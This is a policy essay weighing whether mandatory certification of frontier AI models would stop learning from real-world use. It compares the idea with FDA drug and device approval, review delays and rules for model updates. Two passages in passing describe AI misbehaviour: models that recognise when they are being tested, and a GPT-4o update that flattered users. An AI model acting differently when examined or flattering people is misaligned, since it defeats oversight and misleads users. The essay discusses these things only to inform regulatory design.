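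One surprising result is that, if disasters are very damaging, society should eventually adopt a fast-improving technology more slowly than a slow-improving one. A more capable technology does more harm when it goes wrong. Fast growth also puts most of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses little of their total value. Anyone who argues that AI is moving too fast to wait would have to explain why this reasoning doesn't apply.

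Companies in the model adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage it causes. Taxes tailored to each sector could correct this. If the government can't set such taxes, it can still help by banning the technology from the most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen far enough. OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities had a similar effect.

Gans calls learning that needs no adoption "lab learning", and the disagreement about delay depends on how much of it is possible. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by saying that people can recognise many potential misuses without widespread adoption. There is evidence from AI models for both views. OpenAI's tests revealed Astra's hacking abilities before any customer had the model, but no laboratory could have foreseen all the odd uses people found for GPT-3. Waiting therefore makes most sense for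 dangerous abilities that an examiner can measure, and least sense for faults in tone or everyday usefulness. Both economic models also assume a perfectly informed and public-spirited planner. A real agency might be slow, mistaken or too friendly with the companies, and neither model accounts for that.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether a Pigouvian tax, which makes a business pay for the harm it does to others, could replace approval. They find that it fails here because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each one believes. In the worked example, a developer that sees a 5% chance of having to pay 300 would hold the model back for the first month, since the expected charge of 15 exceeds the benefit of 10. A developer that sees a 1% chance expects a charge of only 3, so it releases the model.

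Their solution has two stages. The regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require an experiment in a sandbox, which here means limited use under supervision. If there is an experiment, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow public release or withdraw the system. In their model, this achieves the best outcome for society. Because the experiment comes before final approval, approval doesn't always prevent learning. The solution works only if limited use is safe enough to try, which is also the question for the weapon in the worked example.

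### What the delay of medicines shows

Opponents of certification often compare it to FDA drug approval. In May 2026, when the White House was reportedly considering a veto over new models, the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* argued that the FDA's process had held back promising medicines and that a similar one would hold back AI. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, had suggested an FDA-style licence, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. The order Trump signed in June ruled out such a licence.

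Delays in approving medicines can be deadly. Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year. During the 6 to 10 months that FDA experts usually take to reach a decision, between 500 and about 830 people would die whom the drug could have saved. Nobody can identify these people, which gives officials another reason to be too cautious.

The benefits of approval are partly invisible too. Patients escape harm when the agency rejects a dangerous drug, or when a company abandons one because it expects a rejection. A fair account of drug delay has to include both the people who died waiting and those who would have taken a harmful drug.

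The AI Now Institute emphasises that approval also produces knowledge, because companies must gather evidence to get it. This has happened in medicine, though Hoffman and Thierer treat release as the source of learning and approval as an obstacle to it.

The comparison probably exaggerates what most AI users lose by waiting. Someone waiting for a new model can usually keep using the last one, whereas a patient waiting for a new drug may have no other treatment. If the existing model already provides nine-tenths of the benefit, users in the worked example lose a benefit of 1 from a month's delay, not 10. They would lose more if the new model had a wholly new use, such as finding software flaws that older models miss. In that case the certifier could let defenders use it early, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

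Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI*, define approval regulation as a licence that depends at least partly on the developer running a required minimum of experiments. They think simply copying the drug system would work badly for frontier AI, but their definition still requires experiments, and it leaves open who should take part in them and when.

### Letting an approved product change

Drug trials are a staged release under supervision. A company typically gives a new drug to a few dozen people, then to a few hundred and then to thousands, and the regulator can stop the process if patients suffer. So people use the drug for years before it has full approval. An AI law could treat release to vetted partners and a limited preview as similar trial stages, so that the developer learned from real use while the examiner could still refuse a general release.

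A greater problem arises after approval, because developers improve a model by changing it. ICLE has pointed out that the FDA's premarket approval suits static devices and conflicts with diagnostic software that keeps learning. Researchers at Stanford University have measured how often developers update such software.

*Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examined 416 AI medical devices that the FDA had approved. These devices are "locked" after approval, so a developer must repeat most of the approval process to make a new change. Developers had updated 101 of the devices at least once, a median of 17 months after the previous approval. They reported retraining the model on new data for only six of the 416. These figures look like strong evidence that approval keeps products from changing.

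The approval rules may be only part of the explanation. Developers did go back to the FDA for the other 95 updated devices, often to add a new function they could advertise. New data and computing time also cost money, and Wu and colleagues suspect that companies earn more from new features than from improving the original model. Some developers may have retrained a model and described the change only vaguely. The rules probably discouraged improvement, but the study can't show how much.

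To test the effects of retraining, the researchers then built models to find collapsed lungs in chest X-rays from three hospitals. They scored the models on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained on images from the National Institutes of Health scored 0.835 there but only 0.645 at Beth Israel Deaconess, a hospital in Boston. Retraining it on 5,000 of the Boston images raised its score in Boston to 0.883 but lowered its score on the National Institutes of Health images to 0.691.

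A rule forbidding the change would have left Boston's patients with a poor model, but the change could have harmed patients at the first hospital if the rules had allowed it without new tests.

The FDA addresses this problem with a predetermined change control plan. The developer describes the changes it expects to make in its original application and can then make them without a new submission. An AI developer could ask for permission to retrain its model against new jailbreaks every week, as long as each version passed a fixed set of tests and refused no more harmless requests than before. The plan can't cover a change that nobody foresaw, and its tests may miss a new kind of fault. But it removes the wait for many routine corrections, which partly answers Thierer's objection about weekly updates.

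Learning from use doesn't happen automatically once a product is on sale, either. *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,350 AI devices by January 2026, yet errors often go unnoticed. When the coronavirus pandemic changed the mix of hospital patients, software that predicted sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, became much less accurate although nobody had altered it. Price also considers the FDA's initial review of medical AI not very thorough. Patients may therefore get the disadvantages of a locked product without a thorough review or proper monitoring, and an AI law could easily have the same result.

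Coleman and Pencina (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, suggest repeating a device's original tests after release, at intervals that start short and grow longer if the results stay stable. For devices whose answers vary by design, hospitals would also collect data on errors and share the totals. The scheme focuses on devices that are both unpredictable and capable of serious harm, partly because the FDA has admitted that it lacks the resources for much wider surveillance. An AI agency could use the same approach, but it would need new questions each time for models that recognise tests.

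Regulators can also approve a product conditionally. Some cancer drugs go on sale on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, provided that the company completes further trials. But a company already earning money from a drug has less reason to finish them. For AI models, regulators could address this by granting temporary approval that expires after, say, six months unless the developer has reported what users did, which safeguards failed and what it changed. The developer would then need to learn from use to keep selling the model.

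### Thirty or sixty days against a four-month doubling

AISI in May 2026 and Anthropic in June both estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every four months. At that rate, that length grows by about 19% in 30 days and 41% in 60 days, the initial and maximum review periods in the American AI Security Act. A model that was the world's best when its developer submitted it might no longer be the best when the examiner finished.

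If every model waits 30 days for certification, the public gets each one 30 days later than it otherwise would. The delay grows with each release only if the developer can't start work on the next model until people have used the current one.

Suppose a company releases a model every four months, or three a year. If it develops the next model during the certification review, it still releases three a year, each a little late. If it has to wait for lessons from users, a 30-day review stretches the cycle to about five months, or 2.4 releases a year, and a 60-day review cuts that to two. OpenAI's cycles seem to overlap. It planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, a month after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, so it could not have been relying on many months of public use.

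Developers have also chosen to wait much longer than 30 days. OpenAI spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4, and took nine months to release all of GPT-2. A compulsory 30-day wait would add little delay if it ran alongside a company's own testing, but considerably more if it began after that testing ended. Officials could reduce the added delay by examining early versions and using the final weeks only to check what had changed.

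The delay matters more when competitors are close behind. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that rivals can match leading models within months, a 60-day review could use up much of an American developer's lead. That time would be largely wasted if the model sat in an official queue, but it could still be valuable if defenders had the model and were repairing their systems.

### Delays without published rules

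The United States has already had some of these problems without a certification law. In June 2026 officials forced Claude Fable 5 offline and asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), Londoño complained that nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous, or what would make them safe enough. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the system a de facto approval regime, and in August the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) came to much the same conclusion.

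Londoño opposes an FDA for AI, but he thinks informal government pressure may be worse. Under a process set by Congress, officials would have to give reasons that scientists could criticise and companies could appeal against. A developer refused certification would then know what to fix, and so would its competitors if the government published the decision. If officials only telephone, the developer learns mainly to stay on good terms with the White House. Certification would therefore block less learning than its opponents fear if the realistic alternative is unpublished pressure, though it would still block more than a truly voluntary system.

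### Which updates would need a new review

Whether certification would block learning from use depends largely on which modifications count as "substantial" under a law such as the American AI Security Act. Requiring certification for every change would delay safety fixes, but dangerous updates would escape review if the law covered only new models. A certifier could sort changes by the risk they add.

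| Change to an approved model | What could go wrong | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring an approved version, or blocking a new jailbreak | The model may refuse more harmless requests | Immediate release, with notice to the certifier |
| New instructions, a new tone or training on user ratings | Behaviour may get worse in ways that users like | Release under an advance plan, with fixed tests and a small trial |
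| New tools, or more computing time for each answer | The model may gain abilities that the examiner never saw | New tests of dangerous abilities, followed by a full review if the results rise sharply |
| A new model, or extensive further training | Both abilities and behaviour may change | Full review |
| Weaker safeguards, or publication of the weights | More people can reach abilities that the approval had restricted | Full review |

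The flattering GPT-4o update would fall in the second row. It made the model no better at hacking or biology, so a certifier concerned only with catastrophic abilities would rightly have let it through. An advance plan would have caught the flattery only if it included a test for it, and OpenAI's launch tests had none. OpenAI could still have restored the earlier version as quickly as it did, because that version would already have had approval.

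Developers might try to avoid review by dividing a large change into many small ones. If each of ten updates made a model 5% better at some dangerous task, none would look substantial, but the gains would compound to 63%. The certifier should therefore compare each update with the last version it examined, not with the previous update.
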